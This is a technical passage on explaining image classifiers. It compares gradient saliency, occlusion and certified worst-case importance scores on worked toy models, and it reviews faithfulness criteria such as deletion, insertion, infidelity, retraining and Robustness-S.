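Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this version gives up the theoretical guarantees, but defend it as a good compromise because of its benchmark scores. Its ImageNet maps may be useful, but they are better described as estimates of sensitivity to random noise than as certified explanations. Success on ImageNet is evidence for this sampled score, but provides little evidence about how well exact or fully certified overlaps would do there.

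### Explaining other classes, and use by people

Fel and colleagues also use EVA to explain classes that the network did not choose. They replace the highest rival logit with the logit of one such class, and separately score perturbations that only brighten pixels and those that only darken them. Subtracting one map from the other gives a signed map. For a handwritten 4, the map for class "9" shows where to add ink and where to remove it to move the network towards "9". As with the asymmetric boxes of Li and colleagues, including the direction of the change gives more information than using its size alone.

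Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, presents EVA alongside other importance methods and reports tests of such methods with users. Importance maps helped users find biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that the maps show which parts of an image a network relies on but not what it detects there. A certified bound can make the location more trustworthy, but it doesn't show what the network detects.

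## The three scores worked out on small models

Models with one to three pixels are small enough to solve by hand, so they show exactly where gradient saliency, occlusion and certified scores agree. The certified scores in these examples use exact bounds on the margin, because loose bounds can assign importance to pixels that have none. Black is 0 and white is 1, and pixel values may fall outside that range unless stated otherwise.

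### A linear model with a black pixel

Suppose the margin for a three-pixel image is

m = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.9

and the image is x = (0, 0.4, 1). Pixel 1 is black, pixel 3 is white, and the margin is 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion to black | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Certified drop at ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Radius in the largest safe box | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

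The gradient is the list of weights. Turning pixel 2 black raises the margin by 0.4, so its occlusion score is negative. For the certified drop, one pixel at a time moves by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by 0.1 times the size of that pixel's weight. Liu and colleagues' box lets each pixel lower the margin by up to a third of its original value, so pixel 1 may move by 1/3 ÷ 2 = 1/6. EVA gives the same scores as the single-pixel drop in this model. For example, the worst-case margin is 0.65 when all three pixels can change and 0.85 when pixel 1 stays fixed, so pixel 1 scores 0.2.

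The size of the gradient, the certified drop and the radius (where smaller means more important) all rank the pixels 1, 2, 3. Occlusion ranks them 3, 2, 1 by size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* explains this reversal by showing that occluding a pixel to zero gives the pixel's value times its average slope between zero and that value. In a linear model the average slope is the weight, so occlusion equals gradient times input and gives pixel 1 a score of 0. With white as the baseline, the occlusion scores become −2, 0.6 and 0, so occlusion misses the effect of pixel 3 instead of pixel 1.

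Unlike occlusion to black, the certified drop gives pixel 1 a nonzero score, but only because the example lets the pixel fall to −0.1, which is below black. Fel and colleagues allow such changes because they define their perturbation ball without a limit on pixel values. If only valid values are allowed, pixel 1 can only get brighter. This raises the margin, so the certified drop is 0. If the pixel's weight were −2, however, brightening it would lower the margin, and the certified drop would be 0.2 while occlusion to black still gave 0. A certified drop over valid values can therefore identify a black pixel as important when the prediction depends on its being black.

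Even where the methods agree, a pixel can score high without being informative about the class. Suppose pixel 2 records only the lighting, and pixel 1 records the object plus half as much of the same lighting. Then 2x₁ − x₂ cancels the lighting and leaves twice the signal from the object. Pixel 2 may have no statistical association with the class, but the classifier can't cancel the lighting without it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists methods that give them importance, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. Certified drops also give pixel 2 importance, with a score of 0.1. These scores are faithful to what the model computes, but they are a fault if the map is supposed to show where the evidence is.

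### Shrinking the perturbation radius

In the linear model, the certified drop is exactly ε times the size of the gradient. For other models this becomes true as ε shrinks. Let D(ε) be the largest fall in the margin when one pixel changes by at most ε, and let g be the margin's slope for that pixel. If the slope exists, then for a change of t

m(x + t) = m(x) + gt + r(t),

where the remainder r(t) becomes negligible compared with t as t goes to 0. The argument has three steps:

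1. Moving the pixel by ε against the slope lowers the margin by |g|ε, give or take the remainder. So D(ε) is at least about |g|ε.
2. No change of at most ε can lower the margin by more than |g|ε plus the largest remainder in the range. So D(ε) is at most about |g|ε.
3. Dividing by ε makes the remainder vanish, which leaves D(ε)/ε → |g|.

For m = x² at x = 0.5, the slope is 1. At ε = 0.5, the largest drop in m is 0.25, which is 0.5 per unit of ε. This ratio is 0.9 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99 at ε = 0.01. In a ReLU network, the ratio usually reaches |g| before ε reaches zero, because the network is exactly linear until the change crosses into another linear region.

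An occlusion score divided by the distance to the baseline value also tends to the slope as that distance shrinks. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a similar limit in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where they score inputs by how the output differs from its value at a reference input. They note that the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input tends to the derivative as the reference approaches the actual input. Choosing between the three methods therefore partly means choosing how large a change to consider. At a very small radius, a certified map ranks pixels as the gradient does and adds only the guarantee.

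At larger radii, certified drops and occlusion are less sensitive than gradients to small ripples in the margin. The ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret use against gradients has a height of 0.001 but can change the slope by 10. Adding it changes the margin by at most 0.001 at any image, so it changes an exact certified drop or an occlusion score by at most 0.002. For a pixel with a slope of 1, the ripple can outweigh the rest of the certified drop only at radii below 0.002, far less than the customary 8/255 (about 0.03).

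### A saturated pixel

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a model of one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

at x = 2. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, although setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1.

The certified drop depends on how far the range extends. Up to ε = 1, the range covers only the flat part, so the drop is 0. At ε = 1.5, x can fall to 0.5 and the drop is 0.5. At ε = 2, the range includes the baseline value of 0, and the drop equals the occlusion score of 1. Whenever the range includes the baseline value, an exact certified drop is at least as large as the occlusion score, because setting the pixel to that value is one of the changes it covers.

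The flat part is a serious limitation at the radii researchers normally use. If we rescale the example so that the pixel is white (x = 1) and the output levels off halfway between black and white, the certified drop is 0 until ε exceeds 0.5. The customary radius of 8/255 is far smaller than that, and even the radius of 0.5 that Fel and colleagues use for EVA just reaches the edge of the flat part.

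The certified drop fails the standard of Sundararajan and colleagues here, as the gradient does, because it is 0 for the only input that changed the output. But that 0 is still correct and useful, since no change of up to ε can lower the output. Whether it is a failure depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of small changes or of removing the input.

### Redundancy and conjunction

Now suppose that the margin depends on two pixels, both equal to 1. If it is max(x₁, x₂), the pixels are redundant, because either one alone keeps the margin at 1. If it is min(x₁, x₂), they form a conjunction, because the margin needs both. Each pixel gets the following score, for ε up to 1:

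| | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion to black | 0 | 1 |
| Single-pixel drop | 0 | ε |
| EVA | ε | 0 |
| Shapley value, black baseline | ½ | ½ |

The max model is like the dog classifier that needs only one visible ear, and the min model is like the one that needs both. When both pixels can change, the worst-case margin is 1 − ε in either model. Fixing one pixel raises the margin to 1 in the max model but leaves it at 1 − ε in the min model, so the EVA scores are ε and 0 respectively.

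Each pixel's Shapley value is ½ in both models, so Shapley values don't distinguish them. With max, the first pixel to appear gets all the credit, and with min, the second does, but each pixel comes first half of the time. The single-pixel drop and EVA together do distinguish the models, since they are (0, ε) for redundancy (max) and (ε, 0) for conjunction (min).

The gradient is undefined at (1, 1), because both functions have a crease where the pixels are equal. The value that software returns there depends on how the network is written. We can write max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, in which case the first version gives all the importance to pixel 2 and the second gives it all to pixel 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Gradients meet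 this requirement wherever they are defined, but the values returned at this tie do not.

The scores also disagree when the pixels are not exactly tied. At (1, 0.9), max has a gradient of (1, 0). With ε = 0.3, the single-pixel drops are 0.1 and 0, and the EVA scores are 0.3 and 0.2. Only EVA gives pixel 2 any importance, because only its score for pixel 2 accounts for pixel 1 darkening enough that pixel 2 becomes the larger. When ε is below 0.1, pixel 1 stays the larger in EVA's worst case, so EVA gives pixel 2 a score of 0, as the gradient does.

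Shrikumar and colleagues give an example that combines redundancy with saturation. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both inputs are 1. The gradient is 0, and setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The single-pixel drop is also 0 for ε up to 1. EVA gives each input a nonzero score, but only when ε exceeds 0.5. At ε = 0.75, for example, both inputs can fall to 0.25, which lowers the output to 0.5. Fixing either input at 1 keeps the output at 1, so each input scores 0.5.

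Scoring the two pixels as one region removes the disagreement in the max and min models. Occlusion then gives the pair a score of 1 in both models, while the certified drop and EVA both give ε. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a related case for grouping by proving that scores for separate features cannot describe some very simple functions that have a single group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. However, a group score no longer shows whether the prediction needs every pixel in the group or just one of them.

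These are the settings in which the scores differ. In the rows with two pixels, ε is at most 1.

| Setting | Size of gradient | Occlusion to black | Single-pixel drop | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black pixel with slope 2 | 2 | 0 | 2ε | 2ε |
| The same, with valid pixel values only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated pixel | 0 | 1 | 0 up to ε = 1, then ε − 1 | 0 up to ε = 1, then ε − 1 |
| Either of two pixels is enough | undefined at a tie | 0 | 0 | ε |
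| Both pixels are needed | undefined at a tie | 1 | ε | 0 |
| Two redundant pixels, saturated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 up to ε = ½, then 2ε − 1 |

### When a score says nothing about nearby behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some importance scores can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes a little. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

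- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over one or more baseline images.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not, so the theorems don't cover them.

Suppose three networks each take a single pixel as input. All three output 1 when the pixel's value is 0.8 and 0 when it is black, but their outputs differ at other values between 0.7 and 0.9.

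| Output from 0.7 to 0.9 | SHAP or integrated gradients from black | Gradient | Certified drop at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from 1.1 to 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

With only one pixel, completeness requires its score to be f(0.8) − f(0) = 1, whatever the network does near 0.8. A positive score therefore does not show that brightening the pixel beyond 0.8 would raise the output, or even change it.

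Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every way the output could depend on a feature within a distance δ, and for every number, some model has exactly that behaviour and gives the feature exactly that score. The proof constructs a function that has the desired behaviour within that range and follows straight lines outside it, with slopes chosen to give the desired score. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range, as a black image normally does, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such functions, as the class of ReLU networks is.

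The main theorem limits how well a user can tell two local behaviours apart from the score alone. If the user's test correctly identifies the second behaviour at least 90% of the time for every model that has it, then for some model with the first behaviour, the test wrongly identifies the second at least 90% of the time. In the worst case, the test is no better than ignoring the score and guessing "second" at random 90% of the time.

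Occlusion is not complete in general. In the max example, its scores add up to 0 although the output differs from the baseline output by 1. But the models in the proof are sums of one-pixel functions, for which occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients with the same single baseline. Occlusion gives a score of 1 for all three networks in the table, so the same counterexamples also apply to it, even though the theorem doesn't mention it.

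The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They tested how well the scores predicted whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the output more, and whether changing the pixel had much effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, but they were also close to guessing on these images, although they did much better on some simpler, tabular data.

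### Whether certified scores escape the theorems

Certified drops are not complete. In the linear example they add up to 0.35, which depends on ε and not on any baseline. The theorem therefore does not apply to them. The proof's construction also does not work against an exact single-pixel drop, because it changes the model outside the range of interest, while a drop with ε = δ depends only on the model's behavior inside that range.

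The drop is still only a partial description of local behaviour. In the table of three networks, it separates the flat network from the other two but gives the rising and falling ones the same score. A pixel that can only raise the output scores 0, the same as a pixel with no effect. A user needs both the upper and lower bounds on the output to establish that a pixel has no effect within ε, and separate bounds for brightening and darkening to learn which direction helps.

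EVA is also incomplete, but for a different reason. With min(x₁, x₂), each pixel has an EVA score of 0 even though the smallest decrease in either one lowers the margin. The output can therefore still be sensitive to a pixel whose EVA score is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of change in the input, and the user wants to know if changing a pixel by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92% of the time. For ten pixels changing together, the number of trials rises to about 20,000. A certified bound can answer the same question for all ten pixels with one calculation if the bound is tight enough.

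They also prove that the gradient can reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. However, how small depends on the model, so a user cannot tell from the gradient alone how large a change it can be trusted for. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this limitation precise for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that the original prediction alone would allow. By this definition, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the slopes have a known maximum size. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slopes can change. Without such a limit, a model can have any gradient at one point and behave quite differently a tiny distance away. Collecting gradients at any finite number of points does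 not help.

Statements about a whole region are more informative. Günther and colleagues show that a box in which every point gets the same label is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth, because some random samples will land in the box and the user then knows their labels. The same reasoning applies to the certified boxes of Liu and colleagues.

It does not apply to every certified score. A single-pixel bound covers only images that match the original at every other pixel. If pixel values vary continuously, a random image has probability zero of being one of them, so the bound does not constrain the output on a random sample unless something else limits how fast the model's output can change. EVA bounds the output over a full region, but its score is the difference between two bounds. A score of 0.5 could come from overlaps of −1 and −1.5, where no image in the ball changes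 the prediction, or from overlaps of 3 and 2.5, where some image does. A user who receives only the importance map cannot tell which, so the bound for the whole ball should accompany it.

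## Criteria of faithfulness and what each one favours

Nobody can tell by eye whether a map is faithful, so researchers score maps with numerical criteria. Most criteria involve changing the image and checking whether the effect on the model's output matches the map. They therefore favour methods that make the same kind of change to compute importance.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score replaces pixels with a baseline value, most important first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The insertion score starts from an image made up entirely of baseline values and restores the original pixels in the same order. For an image with d pixels,

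deletion = (1/d) × Σ f(x with the top i pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/d) × Σ f(x with all but the top i pixels replaced),

where i runs from 1 to d. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Only the order of the pixels matters, so doubling every importance score changes nothing.

In a linear model, replacing pixel k with the value b lowers the logit by wₖ(xₖ − b). The deletion score is lowest when the pixels that cause the largest falls are replaced first. Occlusion with the same baseline gives this order. Picard and colleagues proved this for b = 0, where gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE also give the best order. The plain gradient generally doesn't give it, because it ignores the pixel values.

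They also state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels instead of blacking them out. The order they give is reversed. This noise brightens the pixels, and brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the logit, so starting with the most negative weights gives the lowest deletion score. Their order is optimal if the noise darkens the pixels. In both cases the best order depends on the weights and not on the pixel values, which supports their main point that, even in a linear model, the choice of filling decides which methods can score best.

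Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a pixel that already equals the baseline value has no effect on either curve. If a classifier recognises a dog by its black coat and the test uses black as the baseline, a map that correctly ranks the coat first gets no credit for it.

Altered inputs can distort the scores further because they are unfamiliar to the network. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects vulnerable code. Deleting the 20% of words with the largest gradients lowered the probability of "vulnerable" from 100% to 27.7%, and deleting the top 20% by integrated gradients lowered it to 27.6%, but deleting 20% at random lowered it to 11.9%. A deletion test would therefore rate the random ranking as more faithful, even though it contains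 no information about the network.

### How the filling changes the ranking

Hsieh and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on handwritten digits with several fillings. SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion of single pixels all used black as their own baseline. These are the areas under the curves, which Hsieh and colleagues computed from 5% to 45% of the pixels:

| Ranking | Deletion, black filling | Deletion, white filling | Insertion, black filling | Insertion, white filling |
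|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 648 | 657 | 90 |
| Single-pixel occlusion | 120 | 957 | 707 | 129 |
| Integrated gradients | 135 | 372 | 803 | 207 |
| Plain gradient | 215 | 364 | 393 | 235 |
| Random | 453 | 496 | 121 | 81 |

The three methods that use a black baseline clearly beat the plain gradient with black filling but lost to it with white filling, where the deletion scores of SHAP and occlusion were worse than random. This makes sense for white digits on a black background, because methods with a black baseline rank the white strokes first, and filling those strokes with white changes nothing. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, was steadier. The pattern was less regular on ImageNet, where SHAP's deletion score stayed among the three best for every filling.

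Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 fillings that included noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and local averages. The deletion rankings varied so much that a researcher could pick a filling to favour a particular method. The insertion rankings were steadier, but worryingly this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images within it. Picard and colleagues judged this by measuring how far each partly filled image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from a blank image, so it mostly rewards maps that quickly restore something the network can recognise.

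Picard and colleagues found that the difference between the insertion and deletion scores still depended on the filling once they included fillings that remove more information. Researchers had hoped that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would remove this dependence.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report a more reassuring result in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They compared their own method with RISE and integrated gradients on one network, and the three ranked in the same order whether the filling was noise, black or blur. But they compared only three methods, and the gap between the best and the others was large. Their method had also been trained on all three fillings, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform with a new one.

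### Maps built to score well

If insertion and deletion measure faithfulness, a method can produce faithful maps by optimising them directly. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce the map from the classifier's internal features. For each training image, it draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, fills in the rest and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class. Averaged over k, this probability is the insertion score. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Ra-NEM had the best average of the nine methods that Møller and colleagues compared, though it came fifth on one of the four classifiers.

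A single ranking can be best at every k only if the best set of k + 1 pixels always contains the best set of k. For example, a classifier might give the class a probability of 0.6 when pixel C is visible, 1 when both A and B are visible, and almost 0 when only A or only B is. The best single pixel is then C and the best pair is A and B, so no ranking is best for both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that real networks often violate this condition, but argue that anyone who shows a single map has already assumed it.

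Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve to find out whether a high score can mislead. For each image, their method adjusts nested masks, each keeping a different share of the pixels, to raise the predicted logit, then averages the masks to produce the importance map. The method got the highest insertion score on every network they tested, but its maps were noisy and fragmented, and the same optimisation could induce the target class from an all-black image.

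They then checked whether the masked images reached the right class by the same internal route as the original:

1. Run the original image and find the channel in the last block of features whose removal lowers the predicted probability most. (A channel is the set of outputs of one learned filter.)
2. Set that channel to zero and look for the next one, until the probability falls below half its original value.
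3. Keep all these channels at zero and compute the insertion score again.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one to get a ratio ρ.

For the optimised maps, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82, meaning that the masked images lost only about a fifth of their score without these channels. The original image loses at least half of its probability without them, by construction, so the masked images' scores must have depended largely on other features. Such a map shows which pixels are enough to produce the class, but not which ones produced it in the original image.

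Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, discards any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. This restored the dependence on the original channels but lowered the insertion score somewhat. Their check also relies on a baseline, because it removes channels by setting them to zero. They rejected using average values instead of zeros because averages can introduce signals of their own, the same problem that fillings cause in the image.

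### Infidelity and μFidelity

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the importance scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the scores as a numerical forecast. The tester draws a random change I to subtract from the image and compares the fall that the scores φ predict with the actual fall:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Lower infidelity is better. The tester's choice of perturbation I largely determines which method does best. With Gaussian noise, the scores that minimise infidelity are exactly the average slopes that SmoothGrad computes, and they approach the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. If I turns one random pixel black, the best φₖ is the occlusion score divided by the pixel's value. If I turns random groups of pixels black, the best scores come from a linear fit like LIME's.

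For the saturated pixel, the choice of perturbation I determines which score has the lower infidelity. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is 0. Small noise doesn't change the output, so the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and a score of ½ does worse. If the perturbation removes the pixel by setting it to 0, the output falls by 1. A score of ½ predicts this exactly, since 2 × ½ = 1, while the gradient predicts no change and has an infidelity of 1.

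μFidelity uses a correlation instead of a squared error, so the units of the scores don't matter. Fel and colleagues, who use it to test EVA, draw random sets U that each contain 20% of the pixels and compute

μFidelity = corr(Σ sₖ over the pixels in U, f(x) − f(x with U replaced)).

In a linear model, occlusion scores with the same baseline always reach the maximum of 1. Certified drops are at a disadvantage because they are never negative. Removing a pixel that lowers the logit makes the logit rise, but the pixel's certified drop can only add to the predicted fall.

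### Retraining after removal

Retraining is a response to the problem of unfamiliar images. Under ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the tester replaces the top t% of pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures the lost accuracy:

ROAR(t) = accuracy on the original images − accuracy after removal and retraining.

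A retraining test fills in the pixels that a map highlights and trains a new network on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the map scores. Because the new network was trained on filled-in pixels, their unfamiliarity doesn't lower its accuracy. But it may not use the same evidence as the network that the map explains. Suppose that marks in the left and right corners of each image each reveal the class, and that the original network uses only the left one. A perfectly faithful map highlights only the left mark. When that mark is removed, a new network learns from the right one and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that highlights both marks gets the best score, even though the original network didn't use the right one.

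Maps that cover every copy of the evidence in the dataset thus score well on ROAR, whichever family of methods produced them. Shah and colleagues' comparison of the top and bottom pixels has the same limitation. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map traces a handwritten 7 and the tester paints those pixels grey, the new network can still identify the digit from the shape of the grey area.

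### Randomised weights

The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues changes the network and leaves the image alone. Its usual measure is the rank correlation between the map of the trained network and the map of a network with random weights:

c = rank correlation of s(trained network) and s(randomised network).

A method passes the test if its value is near 0. The test barely distinguishes between gradient saliency, occlusion and exact worst-case drops, because all three depend on the weights. The methods that fail are mainly those like Guided Backpropagation, whose maps come largely from the image.

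The randomisation test is much less useful for ranking the methods that pass it. A map of random numbers has an expected correlation of 0 between the original and randomised networks, which is better than most real methods score. When Hsieh and colleagues randomised only a network's last layer, the correlation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for single-pixel occlusion. This doesn't show that occlusion is the least faithful of the three, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. A region that activates few of their features will matter little to both networks, so faithful maps of the two can be quite similar.

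### Planted ground truth

A researcher who decides what the network has to use can compare the map with a known answer. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds assembled from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The program can draw the same bird again without its beak, which leaves an ordinary-looking picture and no grey patch. One of its measures takes the true importance of part p to be

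t(p) = f(x) − f(x drawn without p)

and computes the rank correlation between t(p) and the total importance the map gives each part. This solves the problem of what to put in place of a part, but the standard is still removal. It suits occlusion best, and it penalises a gradient or a small-radius certified drop that correctly reports a flat output near the image. If either of two parts is enough for the prediction, both have a true importance of 0.

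He et al. avoid removing features by planting a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the network output a chosen class. They continue training a normal network on images that carry the pattern and save copies along the way. For each copy, they record the probability of the chosen class and the share of the pattern's pixels that fall among the top 10% in the importance map. An importance method's score is the correlation between the two. In their illustration, the correlation was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

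This test involves no filling, so methods with a matching baseline have no advantage. However, the correlation ignores the level of coverage, so a map scores equally well whether its coverage rises in step with the probability from 5% to 10% or from 0% to 100%. The network also may not use the whole pattern. He and colleagues assume only that it learns some of the pattern, so a faithful map could leave part of it unmarked.

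### Robustness-S

Hsieh and colleagues replace removal with the smallest adversarial change. For a set S of pixels, Robustness-S is

R(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ has a different prediction and δ is 0 outside S.

If S holds the important pixels, a small change to them should flip the prediction, so R(S) should be low. Flipping it by changing only the pixels outside S should take a large change, so R(complement) should be high. Hsieh and colleagues score a whole map by taking the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of pixels as S and computing the areas under the R(S) and R(complement) curves. They measure the size of δ by its Euclidean length.

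Nobody can compute R exactly for a large network. An attack gives an upper limit, since the smallest change that works can't be larger than one the attack finds, and a verifier gives a lower limit. Hsieh and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and returns to the allowed region, because verifiers were slow and often loose. A weak attack that misses the smallest change overestimates R, which makes a map look worse when the attack changes its important pixels and better when it changes the rest.

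A linear two-class model with margin m makes the preferences of this criterion plain, because there

R(S) = m / √(Σ wₖ² over the pixels in S).

The best set of any size contains the pixels with the largest weights, whatever the pixels' values, so the size of the gradient gives the best possible ranking on both measures. Exact certified drops give the same ranking. The plain gradient also did well on these measures in practice, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest this is because it has no baseline value. Another, more direct reason, seen in the linear model, is that the criterion and the gradient both measure sensitivity to small changes.

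The two versions differ when pixels interact. R(S) resembles the certified drop for a single pixel, since only the chosen pixels change, while R(complement) is closer to EVA, which fixes a region and lets all other pixels change. Suppose the margin is max(x₁, x₂) and both pixels are 1. Changing pixel 1 alone cannot flip the prediction, so ranking it first earns no credit under R(S). It does under R(complement), because the prediction cannot flip while pixel 1 is fixed.

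### Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues also built a method, Greedy-AS, to optimise these measures. (AS stands for "aggregation score".) The version that minimises R(S) works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Draw 5,000 random groups of pixels outside S. For each group G, attack only the pixels in S and G, and record v(G), the size of the smallest successful change.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(G) from which pixels are in G.
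4. Add to S the top 5% of pixels, those whose weights lower v(G) most.
5. Repeat from step 2 until S is large enough.

The order in which pixels enter S gives their importance. For the other measure, the attack changes every pixel except those in S and G, and the method picks the pixels that raise v(G) most.

Random groups help because testing pixels one at a time misses combinations. In the example of the dog that the classifier recognises by either ear, suppose an attack of size 1 succeeds if it is allowed to change both ears. Otherwise it fails, and the program sets v to its maximum of 5. Adding one ear to an empty set leaves v at 5, so a plain greedy search scores an ear the same as a patch of grass. But half of the random groups contain the other ear, and adding the first ear to those groups lowers v from 5 to 1. Averaged over all groups, each ear gets a weight of −2 and the grass gets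 0. When every possible group is included, these weights are the Banzhaf values of game theory, which resemble Shapley values but weight all groups equally.

On digits, the plain greedy search reached an R(S) area of 172, not much better than the 194 of a random ranking, while Greedy-AS reached 83.

Greedy-AS also requires a lot of computation. Ranking half of the pixels takes ten rounds, or 50,000 attacks, and each attack is a 100-step search repeated at several radii. Fel and colleagues add that Greedy-AS has an unfair advantage on Robustness-S, because the test uses the same PGD attack that built the map. Pixels that PGD exploits well count as important in both the map and the test, even if another attack would find smaller changes elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also tested Greedy-AS on deletion and insertion, where it mostly did well, although its deletion score on digits with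 black filling ranked only sixth of nine.

### What EVA's optimality theorem covers

EVA would be a far less expensive way to do well on Robustness-S, and Fel and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect. Let δ* be the smallest change to the whole image that flips the prediction, and let u be the set of pixels that δ* alters. If δ* is unique and EVA's radius ε equals its size, EVA ranks every pixel in u above every other pixel, and its top pixels form the best possible set for R(S) at every size from |u| upwards. The proof has three steps:

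1. Only δ* reaches the decision boundary inside the ball. Fixing a pixel in u rules it out, so the adversarial overlap falls and the pixel gets a positive score.
2. Fixing a pixel outside u leaves δ* available, so the overlap stays the same and the pixel scores 0.
3. The pixels in u therefore come first. Any set that contains u allows δ*, and no set can allow a smaller change.

The second step needs exact overlaps. With certified bounds, fixing an irrelevant region can lower the bound greatly, as in the bird and cat example. The experiments with EVA didn't use exact overlaps. They also used the same ε for every image in a dataset, rather than the distance to each image's closest adversarial change. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the maps that Fel and colleagues tested.

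Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem implies little under the l-infinity norm that EVA uses. That norm counts only the largest change to any pixel, so altering one more pixel by a smaller amount costs nothing. If δ* leaves pixel k alone, there are three possibilities:

- Moving k slightly in some direction would lower the margin. An attacker could then make that move and shrink all the other changes a little, so δ* was not the smallest.
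- Moving k slightly has no effect on the margin. Then there is a second change of the same size that flips the prediction, so δ* was not unique.
- Moving k slightly in either direction would raise the margin. Only this case fits the assumptions, and it requires the pixel to sit exactly at a low point of the margin.

So δ* normally moves almost every pixel. A limit to valid pixel values would also stop some pixels from moving, but EVA's ball has no such limit. In the linear model with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a margin of 1, the closest change moves all three pixels by 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Here |u| is 3, so the theorem guarantees only that the set of all three pixels is optimal, which is true of any ranking. Hsieh and colleagues' curves stop at 45% of the pixels, so if δ* moves more than that, the theorem covers no point on them.

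EVA ranks the pixels of a linear model in the best order at every size because its exact scores there are ε|wₖ|, not because of the theorem. The theorem would be more informative if the norm were the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The smallest input change that flips a linear model's decision would then usually alter only the pixel with the largest weight, which EVA provably ranks first.

### Whether any criterion is neutral

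The three-pixel linear model allows a direct test of neutrality, because every map of it can be computed exactly. The margin is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.9 and the image is (0, 0.4, 1). Occlusion to black ranks pixel 3 first, while gradient size, the certified drop and EVA all rank the pixels 1, 2, 3. In this table, deletion tracks the margin and μFidelity uses sets of one pixel.

| Criterion | Better score | Occlusion to black | Gradient size, certified drop or EVA |
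|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black filling | lower | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| μFidelity, black filling | higher | 1 | −0.39 |
| R(S), S = top pixel | lower | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| R(complement), S = top pixel | higher | 0.45 | 0.89 |

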